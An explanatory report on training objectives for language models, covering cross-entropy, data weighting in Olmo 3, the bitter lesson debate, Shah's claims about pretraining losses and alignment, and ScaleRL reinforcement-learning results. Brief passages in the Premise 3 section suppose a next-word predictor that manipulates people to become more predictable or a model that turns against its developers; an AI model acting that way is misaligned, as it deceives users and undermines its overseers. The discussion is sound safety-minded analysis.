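# Simple training objectives at scale, and where engineered objectives still matter for safety

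## What a training objective is made of

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Large language models have billions of them. The training objective is a quantity computed from the model's outputs. During training, an optimisation algorithm changes the parameters a little at a time to lower (or raise) this quantity.

For decades, much of the skill in machine learning was in writing objectives by hand. Researchers who wanted sharp images or physically possible molecules added terms for sharpness or for the lengths of chemical bonds. More recently, many of the strongest systems have been trained with one general loss on a very large body of data. Whether carefully designed objectives are still useful is partly an empirical question, but it also depends on what counts as part of the objective, which includes more than the loss formula.

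### The general form

Nearly every objective in use fits one template:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_i w_i\,\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) \;+\; \sum_j c_j\,P_j(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_k(\theta) \le \epsilon_k$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters. Each example $i$ in the data set pairs an input $x_i$ with a target $y_i$. The loss $\ell$ is the formula that turns the model's prediction and the target into one number, which is small when the prediction is good. The weights $w_i$ add up to one and set how much each example counts in the average. They are usually equal.

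The terms $P_j$ are penalties. Each measures something undesirable, such as needless size or a gap in accuracy between two groups of people, and its coefficient $c_j$ sets how much the penalty counts. The last part holds the constraints, each of which requires a measured quantity $g_k$ not to exceed a level $\epsilon_k$. Below, "objective" means all of these parts together, including the data.

Penalties and constraints look similar when written as formulas, and engineers often use one when they mean the other. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that using a penalty is a mistake when a requirement is not negotiable, because a large enough gain elsewhere in the objective can outweigh the penalty. Their example is a language model that must produce no unsafe responses. If that requirement is written as a penalty, training may make a tradeoff that nobody specified,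 accepting a few unsafe responses for a little more helpfulness.

They also give a toy problem in which no penalty weight works. The goal is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below some limit, say 0.5. The solution is $x = \pi/6$, where $\sin x$ equals the limit. If a penalty replaces the limit, the goal becomes minimising $\cos x + c \sin x$. For any $c$ below 1, the minimum is at $x = \pi/2$, where $\sin x$ is twice the limit. For any $c$ above 1, it is at $x = 0$, which easily meets the limit but gives the worst possible value of $\cos x$. At $c = 1$ these two extremes tie, and $\pi/6$ is still not a minimum.

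In other problems, a suitable penalty coefficient exists but takes repeated training runs to find. Ramirez and colleagues needed seven full runs, each with a different coefficient, to get a network with half its parameters at zero. Methods that adjust the penalty automatically during training can do it in one. The researchers do not want every preference turned into a constraint, and they concede that a model can satisfy a constraint on the training data and violate it on new data.

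### Cross-entropy and next-token prediction

The simple loss in most of this report is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 when that probability is 0.5, 0.01 when it is 0.99, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. Each halving of the probability adds 0.69, so the loss has no upper bound, and confident mistakes produce very large losses.

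Cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability the model gives the correct answer. Suppose a prescription should continue with "5 mg" and the model gives that a probability of 0.5. The loss is 0.69 whether the other half went to "6 mg" or "500 mg". A great strength of cross-entropy is that it is smallest, on average, when the predicted probabilities match the frequencies in the data, but it does not account for some wrong answers being worse than others.

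Next-token prediction applies this loss to text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) gives the usual vocabulary size as 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. At each position, the model uses the preceding tokens to assign a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The target is the actual next token, and the total loss is the sum of the losses at all positions. A document of 1,000 tokens therefore yields 999 training examples without anyone having to label them. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 100,000 tokens has a loss of about 11.5 per token, and training reduces the loss from there.

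### The stages of training

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. The model learns to predict the next token in trillions of tokens of web pages, books, papers and computer code. Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a well-documented example because the institute published the data and code along with the finished models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the larger version, with 32 billion parameters, was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens. Next came "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens from a smaller, more selective collection, about a fifth of which was machine-written mathematics, and then a stage on long documents. These three stages took about 47 of the 56 days between the start of training and the evaluation of the first finished model. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but has had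 little practice as an assistant.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. It often begins with more cross-entropy training, now on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers (about 2.25 million of them for the larger Olmo model). A second step trains on preferences, which are pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the worse answer to the better one, relative to where it started. Krishnamurthy derives this loss, known as direct preference optimization. It is closely related to cross-entropy, with the model predicting which of the two answers is preferred.

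Reinforcement learning, usually the last step, trains the model without target text. The model writes its own answers, a procedure gives each one a score called the reward, and training raises the probability of answers that scored well. For mathematics, the Olmo team used a program that compares the final answer with a reference and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If the model writes eight solutions to a problem and two are right, the average reward is 0.25. Each right solution is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below, and training raises or lowers their probabilities accordingly. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every score equals the average, so training has no reason to adjust any of them. In the template above, the loss is minus the reward, and the data set consists of the model's own attempts, which change as the model changes.

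During reinforcement learning, many teams add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. They measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. Krishnamurthy presents reward minus a KL term as the common form of most modern methods, and at one point calls the term a constraint. By the definitions above it is a penalty, since a high enough reward can outweigh it. The penalty is optional. Ettinger and colleagues removed it and report that training stayed stable and did not over-optimise the reward.

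### Frequency in the data is weight in the loss

Take a data set of two examples, A and B, with losses of 0.69 and 4.6. The average is 2.65. Now put a second copy of A into the data set and change nothing else:

$$\frac{\ell(A) + \ell(A) + \ell(B)}{3} \;=\; \tfrac{2}{3}\,\ell(A) + \tfrac{1}{3}\,\ell(B) \;\approx\; 2.00$$

The right-hand side is also the objective for a single copy of each example, with A weighted twice as heavily as B. The two objectives are the same function of the parameters, so they have the same slope everywhere and the same minimum. Deleting an example gives it weight zero. *Efficient Augmentation via Data Subsampling* (2018) notes the same effect in practice when altered copies of chosen images are added to a training set, which implicitly multiplies the weight of those images by two or more.

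So whoever selects the data is setting the $w_i$. Olmo 3 shows how far this can go, even under a loss that hardly anyone would call designed. Ettinger and colleagues sorted their web text into 480 bins, using 24 topics and 20 grades of quality within each topic, and chose how often to repeat each bin. Their example curve drops the worst 40% of the text and includes the best 5% seven times. The program that graded quality was trained on examples of good text that the team picked, including chatbot conversations and lay explanations written for an online forum. A page resembling those examples could therefore appear seven times in the training data while another page on the same topic was left out.

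The team set the balance between topics by a further round of optimisation. They trained many models of 30 million parameters, each on a different mixture, and measured how well each predicted the correct answers to a suite of test questions. They then fitted a formula to predict the score from the mixture, and chose the mixture with the best predicted average. It gave science and software a far larger share than they have on the web. When the team tried the mixture on models of a billion parameters, the average score improved, though 13 of the 54 tasks got worse. A test suite that leaned towards mathematics or code produced a different mixture and a model better at that subject. The weights in this "plain" objective therefore reflect a good deal of judgement about what the model should be good at.

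*Misaligned by Design* (2025) describes resampling as a change to the training data and reweighting as a change to the training incentives. This distinction fairly describes which file the engineer edits, but it is misleading about what training minimises, because the summed loss is the same either way.

The equivalence has limits in practice, though, because training estimates the average from small random batches. An example with a weight of 100 turns up rarely and then moves the parameters 100 times as hard as usual, whereas 100 copies give many ordinary nudges. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) calls the two methods statistically equivalent and shows that copying tends to work better under this kind of training.

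Weighting examples has a deeper limit when a network can fit its training data completely. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that example weights shape a deep classifier early in training, but that their effect fades with each further pass over the data. Intuitively, if the loss on every example can fall to nearly zero, so can the total, whatever the weights. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports consistent results from a small repeat on toy data and on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. This limit probably matters less for pretraining language models. The same opening words can continue in many ways, so the losses cannot all reach zero, and the Olmo team repeated no web text more than seven times. The limit may matter more in post-training, where data sets are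 smaller and models pass over them more than once.

### Four places where design can enter

A designer can work on the loss, the data, the reward or the constraints. A simple objective has one general loss or reward, few hand-set terms, and little built-in knowledge of the task. An engineered objective has terms, weights or limits that someone chose to produce a particular property. How the two differ depends on which of the four parts the designer is working on.

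| Place | Simple | Engineered |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | One general formula for every example, such as cross-entropy | Added terms or unequal costs, such as a higher cost for a missed tumour than for a false alarm |
| Data | Material as collected, each item counted once | Filtering, repetition, a chosen balance of topics, examples written for the purpose |
| Reward | 1 for success and 0 for failure | Partial credit, hints along the way, deductions for particular faults |
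| Constraints | None | A stated level that the trained model must meet |

Few real systems fall in the same column of the table in every row, so the loss alone doesn't show how simple a system's training is. Olmo 3's pretraining loss is close to the simple end. It is cross-entropy plus one penalty, with a coefficient of 0.00001, that keeps the model's raw outputs (logits) from drifting to extreme values. But its data are heavily engineered. Its reward for mathematics is about as simple as a reward can be, but for open-ended conversation another language model reads the answer and scores it between 0 and 1, and everything that went into training and instructing that judge becomes part of the objective.

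### Scale, and two separate questions

Scale means the size of the model, the amount of data, and the amount of computation used in training, which combines the two. Researchers have found that when model and data grow together, the pretraining loss falls along a smooth curve, roughly $L(C) = L_\infty + a\,C^{-b}$, where $C$ is computation and $L_\infty$ is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. This is a power law, so each tenfold increase in computation shrinks the removable part by the same factor. With an exponent $b$ of 0.05, chosen here for illustration, that factor is about 0.89, and halving the removable loss takes about a million times the computation. The gains are slow but steady, and they don't require a new loss function. However, the curve is specific to a data set. It predicts how well a larger model will predict more text of the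 same kind, and other skills improve only to the extent that the text exercises them.

A change to the objective can make performance rise faster with computation, which is a gain in compute efficiency, or it can move the ceiling, the performance that the method approaches as computation grows. Efficiency gains matter less as computation gets cheaper, but a higher ceiling remains just as important. Telling the two effects apart requires training at several scales and comparing the models on a common test, because the values of two different losses are not in the same units.

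All this concerns whether a better-designed loss still makes a model more capable when it has plenty of data and computation. Whether the design still changes the properties that matter for safety is a separate question, and the two can have different answers. For example, a term that penalizes "500 mg" more heavily than "6 mg" might leave average accuracy unchanged, or lower it slightly, and still be worth having.

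## The argument that a simple loss and enough data suffice

The case for plain losses is scattered over papers, essays and comment threads. Put together, it has four premises:

1. Cross-entropy reaches its minimum when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data, and nowhere else.
2. Knowledge that researchers write into a system by hand helps small systems and limits large ones.
3. The data set determines far more about the finished model than the loss does.
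4. Only some simple losses keep paying off as computation grows, and next-token prediction is one of them.

If all four hold, a team with plenty of data and computation should train by next-token prediction and spend its effort on something other than the loss.

The first premise has a short mathematical proof, but only experiments can settle the other three. The second and fourth generalise from the history of the field and from engineers' experience. The third starts from a count of bits but draws a conclusion about how trained models behave.

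### Premise 1: only the true distribution minimises cross-entropy

Suppose that when web pages ask whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, the next word is "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time. (The figures are invented, and the medical evidence points to "no".) A model gives "yes" the probability $q$ and "no" the remaining $1-q$. Its average loss on this question is

$$L(q) = -0.8\ln q - 0.2\ln(1-q)$$

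Suppose one of two outcomes occurs 80% of the time in the data, and a model assigns it probability $q$. The average cross-entropy loss is $-0.8\ln q - 0.2\ln(1-q)$, which is 0.69 at $q=0.5$, 0.50 at $q=0.8$ and 0.93 at $q=0.99$. Its slope, $-0.8/q + 0.2/(1-q)$, is zero only at $q=0.8$, so the model minimizes its loss by matching the frequency in the data.

For any true frequency $p$, the loss splits into two parts:

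$$-p\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q) \;=\; \underbrace{-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)}_{\text{entropy of the data}} \;+\; \underbrace{p\ln\tfrac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\tfrac{1-p}{1-q}}_{\text{KL divergence from data to model}}$$

The entropy does not contain $q$, so training cannot change it. The KL divergence is never negative, because $\ln x \le x-1$ for every positive $x$, with equality only at $x=1$. The negative of the KL divergence is therefore at most $p(q/p-1)+(1-p)\left(\frac{1-q}{1-p}-1\right)$, which is zero. The divergence itself is zero only when $q=p$. The same proof works for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, with one term per token. In the example, the entropy is 0.50, and a model that gives "yes" a probability of one half adds a KL divergence of 0.19 to it.

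Like cross-entropy, the squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for "yes", 0 for "no") has its minimum at $q=p$. Counting wrong answers is simpler than either but lacks this property. A model that always answers "yes" is wrong 20% of the time, and no other policy does better, so a model can minimize this loss without learning that "no" ever occurs.

The identity also explains the shape of the scaling curve $L(C) = L_\infty + a\,C^{-b}$. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) interpret the constant $L_\infty$ as an estimate of the data's entropy and the shrinking term as an estimate of the KL divergence. They assume unlimited data and a network that could match the data exactly if large enough. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) divides the KL term into errors due to finite data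 and finite model size, both of which shrink with scale.

A model can still be learning a lot when its loss curve looks flat. Henighan and colleagues fitted a curve of loss against computation for models that generate images of 32 by 32 pixels. On that curve, going from 1 to 100 petaflop-days (a petaflop-day is $10^{15}$ operations a second for a day) lowers the loss from 2.35 to 2.30, or about 2%. But 2.21 of the loss is entropy, which no model can remove, so the remaining part, the KL divergence, falls from 0.14 to 0.09, or by more than a third. When the team retrained its image models to classify photographs, larger models kept making fewer errors even at sizes where the image-generation loss had levelled off. The team could not estimate the entropy of language, even with results from the largest models of 2020.

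Training a model to match its data is supposed to make it capable because some text can't be predicted without skill. Gwern Branwen's essay on the *scaling hypothesis* is the best-known statement of this view, and Rohin Shah (2021), in *[AN #156]: the Scaling Hypothesis*, summarises it using the example of a model that predicts text one character at a time. Guessing evenly among 64 characters gives a loss of 6 bits per character. Learning how common each letter is lowers the loss to 4 or 5 bits, and learning words and grammar lowers it to about 2. By then the sentences read well individually but contradict each other, and correcting such an error may lower the loss by only ten-thousandths of a bit. To finish a sentence about someone who has six eggs and finds fourteen more, the model has to add. Arithmetic lowers the average loss so little that the model learns it late in training, after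 the larger and easier reductions.

### A perfect copy of the data is not what users want

In the knuckles example, the only model with the lowest possible loss gives the wrong answer 80% of the time. A better-informed model that gave "yes" a probability of 0.01 would have a loss of 3.69, more than seven times the minimum, and training would push it back towards the wrong answer. More computation does not help, because it brings the model closer to the 80% error rate.

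Beren Millidge, a machine-learning researcher, develops this objection in *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025). At first, a model that knows nothing can get closer to the truth and predict text better by learning ordinary facts. Later, further gains in prediction come from modelling more precisely how people get things wrong. He imagines a model that has worked out how to make advanced AI safe, and a user who prompts it with "The solution to alignment is:". The model would not write down the solution, because it has learned that people on the internet regard the problem as unsolved, which makes some other continuation the most likely. Presenting the prompt as part of a textbook from 2050 doesn't help much, because today's web pages that begin that way don't contain the solution either. Training on questions and answers changes which text the model imitates, but the imagined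 author of the answers is still not omniscient.

A system that can predict every writer on the internet might need to know more than any one of them, since it has to model whatever produced all their text. Millidge accepts that this could be true and that models may hold undiscovered combinations of facts, but he questions whether we could get them out. A prompt detailed enough to make a discovery the most likely continuation might already contain most of that discovery. He also points out that many explanations can fit the same text, and that even a perfect reasoner who can only read, and never run an experiment, may be unable to choose among them.

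The theorem also does not cover text unlike the training data. Henighan and colleagues trained models on generated mathematics problems and then tested them on harder ones. How well a model did on the harder problems depended mainly on how well it did on problems as hard as those in training. Larger models did better on the harder problems, but no better than smaller models that matched them at the training difficulty.

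Real models also stop short of the minimum, and a small gap per token adds up over a long answer. If the KL divergence is 0.01 per token, it is 10 over 1,000 tokens, so the model typically gives a whole document about 22,000 times less probability than it should. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) concludes that later stages of training need coverage, meaning that good answers have enough probability to turn up when the model writes many attempts. Low loss per token does not by itself guarantee that those stages will work. In one of the paper's experiments, the gap over whole sequences was large, yet coverage was good, and picking the best of many attempts succeeded. The paper attributes this to a bias in next-token training itself. The result favors the simple loss, but it comes from an experiment and does not follow from the identity.

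Entropy limits what scale or loss design can achieve. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, separates uncertainty that more context would remove, such as uncertainty about a fact the model could look up, from uncertainty that arises because the task has no single right answer, as in creative writing. Only the first kind can be reduced, by giving the model better context. So when a model's answers vary, a search tool or a clearer question may fix the problem without a change to the loss.

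### Premise 2: hand-written knowledge helps small models and limits large ones

Rich Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that seventy years of AI research show that general methods that exploit computation are eventually the most effective, by a large margin. He writes that most researchers work as if their available computation were fixed, in which case human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and far more of it becomes available in slightly more time than a typical project takes.

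Sutton's main examples are games. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had spent years encoding how people understand chess. Computer Go followed the same pattern twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods in the 1970s beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton says that in each case built-in knowledge helped in the short term but then stopped producing gains, and sometimes held back further progress.

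Sutton never mentions loss functions, so applying his lesson to them is an inference, though a reasonable one. A loss term that rewards sharp edges in a generated image is based on a researcher's theory of what makes images good, and that theory can be wrong in the same way as a theory of chess. But even Sutton's examples of success include some human design. He notes that modern vision networks, one of those examples, still build in convolution (applying the same small filter at every position in the image) and certain invariances.

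Millidge's essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) gives a statistical account of why the lesson might hold. More data and computation can average away variance, the error from noisy or limited evidence, but they cannot remove bias, the error from a wrong assumption. Suppose a designed method has an error of $1 + 10/n$ after $n$ examples, where the 1 comes from an assumption that is slightly false, and a plain method has an error of $100/n$. With 10 examples, the designed method has a much lower error, 2 compared with 10. The errors are equal at 90 examples. With 1,000, the designed method's error is still 1.01, while the plain method's has fallen to 0.10.

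These numbers are only an illustration, but they show that the premise assumes the hand-written knowledge is approximate. If that knowledge is exactly right, the 1 disappears and the designed method stays ahead at every $n$, though by a shrinking margin. The bitter lesson therefore applies to approximate knowledge, which describes most human knowledge of chess, speech and images so far.

The argument applies even less to loss terms that describe what people want. When a hospital decides to penalise a missed tumour more than a false alarm, it is stating a preference. Scans don't contain that preference, so there is no reason to expect a model to learn it from more of them.

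### Human knowledge enters through the data

In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Anna Rogers (2026) separates two readings of Sutton. The hard reading is that scale is all anyone needs, and she doubts that many language researchers believe it. The soft reading is that methods relying on human knowledge have historically lost to methods relying on computation. She objects to using language models as evidence for the soft reading, because Sutton had in mind the knowledge that researchers put into their systems and left out the knowledge that people put into the training text.

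Rogers thinks the reasoning went wrong in its comparison with games. A chess program can generate as many games as needed and select which positions to learn from, and every result is equally reliable. But people had to write each page of text, so model builders must take what exists, and its quality depends on what the writer was trying to do. Rogers also points to the practice of testing different selections of training data and keeping whichever scores best on chosen benchmarks, much as the Olmo team did with its small trial models. To her, this resembles the old practice of writing hundreds of rules, except that hundreds of examples now replace each rule. This approach covers common patterns well but misses many rare ones that nobody has identified.

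She is right that language models have not succeeded without human knowledge. But her objection does little to weaken the case for a simple loss, because if the knowledge comes in through the text, it does not have to come in through the loss. Defenders of next-token prediction already believe this. She also seems too pessimistic about machine-written text for some subjects. In her slides she says that it can teach a model the form of a summary or an answer but cannot supply new facts. Where a program can check the result, as in much of mathematics and coding, a model can write many attempts, keep those that pass, and learn things that were not in anyone's text. Millidge makes this point in his 2025 essay and adds that the process stops where nobody can judge the answers.

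In a September 2025 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton*, Sutton called it "an interesting question" whether language models count as a victory for his bitter lesson. They use massive computation but also take in a great deal of human knowledge, and he said that systems that learn from experience may overtake them. He also objects that language models have no ground truth, because they don't predict what will happen next in the world and then find out. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, answers that a model can predict a user's reply if asked to. Andrew Trask's response, *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, argues that giving up imitation would mean relearning what evolution and culture have already worked out, which would take an enormous amount of computation. If Trask is right, Sutton's own reason for preferring general methods, that they get the most from the computation available, is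 also a reason to train on human text.

### Premise 3: the data set determines more than the loss

In his newsletter, Shah, who worked at DeepMind, drew a conclusion for safety research from Branwen's essay. He wrote that if scale works as Branwen thinks, the objective of predicting the next word is "relatively unimportant" in determining what the trained system is like, and the data set matters much more. A comment under the newsletter, evidently Shah's own, expands this into four claims. He calls a model "aligned" if it does, roughly, what people intend.

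- **Claim 1.** Any alignment method that can compete has to involve pretraining, because pretraining is the only known way to get strong abilities from abundant, nearly free data. The pretrained part might be the system that people use or the model that scores its answers.
- **Claim 2.** For any reasonable pretraining loss, there is some data set of feasible size, possibly a very odd one, that would produce an aligned model with no further training.
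- **Claim 3.** If nobody controls the data set, the choice among simple pretraining losses mostly doesn't matter, and the resulting models will have roughly similar properties.
- **Claim 4.** A model that has learned to predict the next word need not be "trying" to predict the next word.

He gives three arguments for claim 2. The first treats each example as an equation and each parameter as an unknown, so with more examples than parameters, the data should roughly determine the model. The second is that the choice of loss supplies tens of bits of information, while the data set supplies millions. The third is that if an already aligned model writes a large body of text and a new model is trained to predict that text, the new model should be aligned too.

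The argument from copying is the strongest, because it is the theorem about cross-entropy applied to a well-chosen distribution. It shows that a suitable data set exists if an aligned model does, but not how to make either. Researchers have since proposed aligning models through their data alone. The equation argument is incomplete, because a system with more equations than unknowns usually has no exact solution. Olmo 3 had about 170 training tokens for each of its 32 billion parameters, so it certainly had more equations than unknowns. Training finds a compromise, and the loss determines which one. For example, if a model with a single parameter must summarise the numbers 1, 2 and 9, two simple losses give different answers from the same data. Squared error gives the mean, 4, and absolute error gives the median, 2.

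This example also suggests when claim 3 should hold. Cross-entropy and squared error on probabilities both have their minimum at the true frequencies, so with enough data and a flexible enough network they lead to the same model. The choice between them affects only how fast training reaches it. Losses with different minima lead to different models no matter how much data there is.

The comparison of bits is harder to interpret, because the number of alternatives does not measure how much difference the choice makes. Ten bits are enough to choose among 1,024 losses, while a data set is a choice among vastly more alternatives. Yet putting a minus sign in front of the loss takes only one bit and produces a model that gives the correct answer as little probability as possible. Shah excludes such cases by asking for a "reasonable" loss, which is fair, but the argument then depends heavily on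 what counts as reasonable.

Shah calls claim 3 probably the weakest link in his argument, since the loss could still have some influence even if most of it came from the data. One reader compared the choice of loss to the choice of computer. Any program that runs on one general-purpose computer can be translated to run on another, but a program that is short and easy to write for one may be long and awkward for the other. Similarly, every reasonable loss may be compatible with an aligned model while some losses make one far more likely. The reader suggested fixing the loss and asking what share of possible data sets would produce an aligned model, perhaps giving more weight to data sets that are easy to specify. Shah agreed with the criticism and said his argument had not established that the pretraining loss basically doesn't matter for alignment, though he still believed it.

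Claim 4 depends on claim 3. If, as claim 3 implies, a model trained to predict the next word is nearly the same as one trained to fill in words missing from the middle of a sentence, then most stories that infer a model's goals from its loss must be wrong. One such story is that a next-word predictor wants its predictions to come true, and would nudge people into becoming more predictable if it could. The same reasoning would give the fill-in model a different goal. Another reader objected that this leaves us with no idea what the model would try to do, and that turning against its developers would remain a real possibility. Shah accepted that as well. So little influence from the loss is not evidence that the model is safe.

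Later experience with reinforcement learning gives another reason to distrust counts of bits, since a few bits that bear on the task can evidently change a model a great deal. According to Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, a token of pretraining text carries at most about 16 bits, while a reward for success carries a single bit after thousands or even millions of tokens. That count implies that reinforcement learning should teach a model almost nothing, but Millidge replies in his 2026 essay that it often produces strong gains in as few as ten training steps. He argues that most of the bits in pretraining are irrelevant to any particular task, whereas the one bit of reward is entirely about the task. He also reports that training a model by cross-entropy on its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning, and concludes that the objective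 makes the difference, not the data. But reinforcement learning also uses the failed attempts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. Millidge labels the essay speculative, and it presents no experiment of its own.

### Premise 4: only some simple losses scale

Many simple losses have been disappointing at large scale, so simplicity alone can't explain success. In an August 2026 essay, Millidge says he thinks a loss should fall only when the model gets better at modeling the data, each example should carry a lot of information, training should be stable, and the loss should be efficient to compute in parallel. Next-token prediction does well on all four. A model cannot lower its loss without predicting the actual text, every token is a target, and because the training text already supplies the preceding tokens, the computer can work on all positions in a document at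 once.

Classification gives a model less information to learn from. In a dataset with 1,000 categories, each photograph's label carries at most 10 bits, and a model can often predict the label from a small part of the picture. If most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand, the model can usually tell them apart by the background alone. Once it predicts the labels correctly, training on this loss does little to make it learn anything else about the image.

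Contrastive losses train a model to give similar internal descriptions to two versions of the same item, such as two crops of one photograph, and different descriptions to different items. Millidge objects that these losses need careful design to rule out shortcuts. If two crops of a photograph have the same tint, for example, a model could match them by colour and ignore what they depict. Like classification, contrastive training often doesn't require the model to keep all the information in the data.

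Adversarial training has a different problem. One network generates images while a second learns to tell them from real ones, so each network's loss depends on how good the other currently is. In theory, the generated images end up following the true distribution, but Millidge says that in practice training is highly unstable and can get stuck in a bad state if either network gets too far ahead. He is less critical of diffusion, in which a model learns to remove noise from images. That loss preserves all the information, but the task is nearly impossible with a lot of noise and trivial with very little, so most of the learning happens at intermediate noise levels.

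A software bug can create a shortcut even in next-token prediction. Some methods process a whole sequence at once and can accidentally leak information about later tokens to the model while it is predicting them. Millidge reports that small models often lack the capacity to exploit such a leak, so their training looks normal, while large models do exploit it and their training collapses for no obvious reason. A fault in an objective can therefore stay hidden in small trials and appear only in the expensive, large-scale run.

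Millidge calls his essay an oversimplified account of what practitioners know, and he thinks scaling requires suitable data, network design, optimisation and computing infrastructure as well as a suitable loss. He also wrote his conditions for the loss after next-token prediction had succeeded, so we would expect it to meet them. A better test would train models with several losses on the same data, at several sizes, and check whether the conditions predict which models keep improving with size.

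The conditions measure how well a loss teaches a model about its data. A loss that adds a penalty for assigning probability to "500 mg" when the right dose is "5 mg" deliberately violates the first condition, because the data distribution no longer minimizes the loss. The model that does minimize it gives the dangerous answer less probability than its frequency in the text.

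## Post-training losses: faster learning or a higher ceiling

Next-token prediction is the standard loss for pretraining, but post-training has no standard loss. Researchers have proposed dozens, usually on the evidence that a new loss beat an older one after the same amount of training. That comparison doesn't show whether the new loss improves compute efficiency or raises the performance ceiling.

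### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, separate the two effects by fitting a curve to a model's progress during reinforcement learning:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R(C)$ is the model's average success rate on held-out problems after computation $C$, $R_0$ is the starting rate, and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and the exponent $B$ sets how steeply the success rate rises around that point. These values are specific to one model and one data set.

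The researchers found that the power law that works for pretraining was unreliable here. When they fitted one to the first half of their longest run, it predicted a ceiling of 1.0, meaning the model would eventually solve every problem. The curve above predicted 0.645, and the run levelled off near 0.65.

For example, suppose two invented methods both start at 0.20 and have $B = 2$. The fast one has a ceiling of 0.50 and a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour). The slow one has a ceiling of 0.70 and a midpoint of 4,000 GPU-hours.

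| GPU-hours | Fast method | Slow method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| 2,000 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| 4,000 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| 8,000 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 16,000 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The curves cross at about 4,600 GPU-hours, so a team that stopped at 4,000 and chose the method with the better score would end up with the one that scores lower in longer runs.

### What moved the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train an 8-billion-parameter model to solve math problems. At each training step, the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 48 problems, and a program scored every solution 1 or −1 according to its final answer. The team tested the model on 1,000 held-out problems every 100 steps.

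The ScaleRL researchers first changed one design choice at a time, in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. They then combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL and reversed each choice in turn, keeping the others, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Finally, they trained with ScaleRL for 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first 50,000 closely predicted the results for the rest of the run.

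According to the paper's summary, most of the details affect efficiency and barely change the ceiling. These include how to average the loss over solutions of different lengths, how to rescale the scores, and the curriculum, which dropped problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time. The curriculum may not belong on this list, since its first-round test showed a higher ceiling. Two changes, a different type of loss and more precise arithmetic, raised the ceiling a good deal in the first round.

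The losses differ in how they handle out-of-date solutions. Training saves time by generating solutions on some processors while others update the parameters, so each solution comes from a slightly older version of the model. The loss corrects for this using the ratio of each token's probability under the current model to its probability under the older version.

DAPO, a widely used loss, limits the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. In one of the recipes the team compared, the upper limit is 1.26. Once a token in a successful solution passes that limit, it drops out of the update. This affects unlikely tokens most. A token whose probability has gone from 0.010 to 0.013 is over the limit, while a token that started at 0.80 can never reach it, because 1.26 times 0.80 is more than 1. CISPO also caps the ratio, but only as a weight, so a token over the cap still contributes to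 the update. GSPO computes one ratio for the whole solution.

In the first round, CISPO and GSPO both reached much higher ceilings than DAPO. Raising the upper limit in DAPO improved its ceiling up to a point and then lowered it, which would make sense if some unlikely tokens are important steps in a solution and others are noise. The team chose CISPO over GSPO because several GSPO runs collapsed partway through.

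The arithmetic problem arises because the software that generates solutions and the software that trains the model on them compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, which distorts the ratio. Using 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 without changing the objective as written.

The same swap of losses that moved the ceiling in the earlier recipe changed only the speed of learning in the second round. When the team put DAPO back in place of CISPO in ScaleRL, the ceiling hardly changed, but the exponent $B$ fell from 2.01 to 1.77. Going back to less precise arithmetic also made little difference to the ceiling. Every variant in this round had a ceiling within about 0.02 of the others, and three identical runs of ScaleRL differed by nearly that much.

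Khatri and colleagues still advise keeping both changes, because CISPO works about equally well across a wide range of caps and the precise arithmetic helped a larger model, Llama 4 Scout. They also report that the precise arithmetic gives large gains with losses like DAPO by reducing numerical instability. Those gains suggest that part of DAPO's low ceiling in the first round came from rounding errors, to which CISPO was less sensitive. If the rest of the recipe is sound, the loss type matters less for the ceiling than the first-round results imply.

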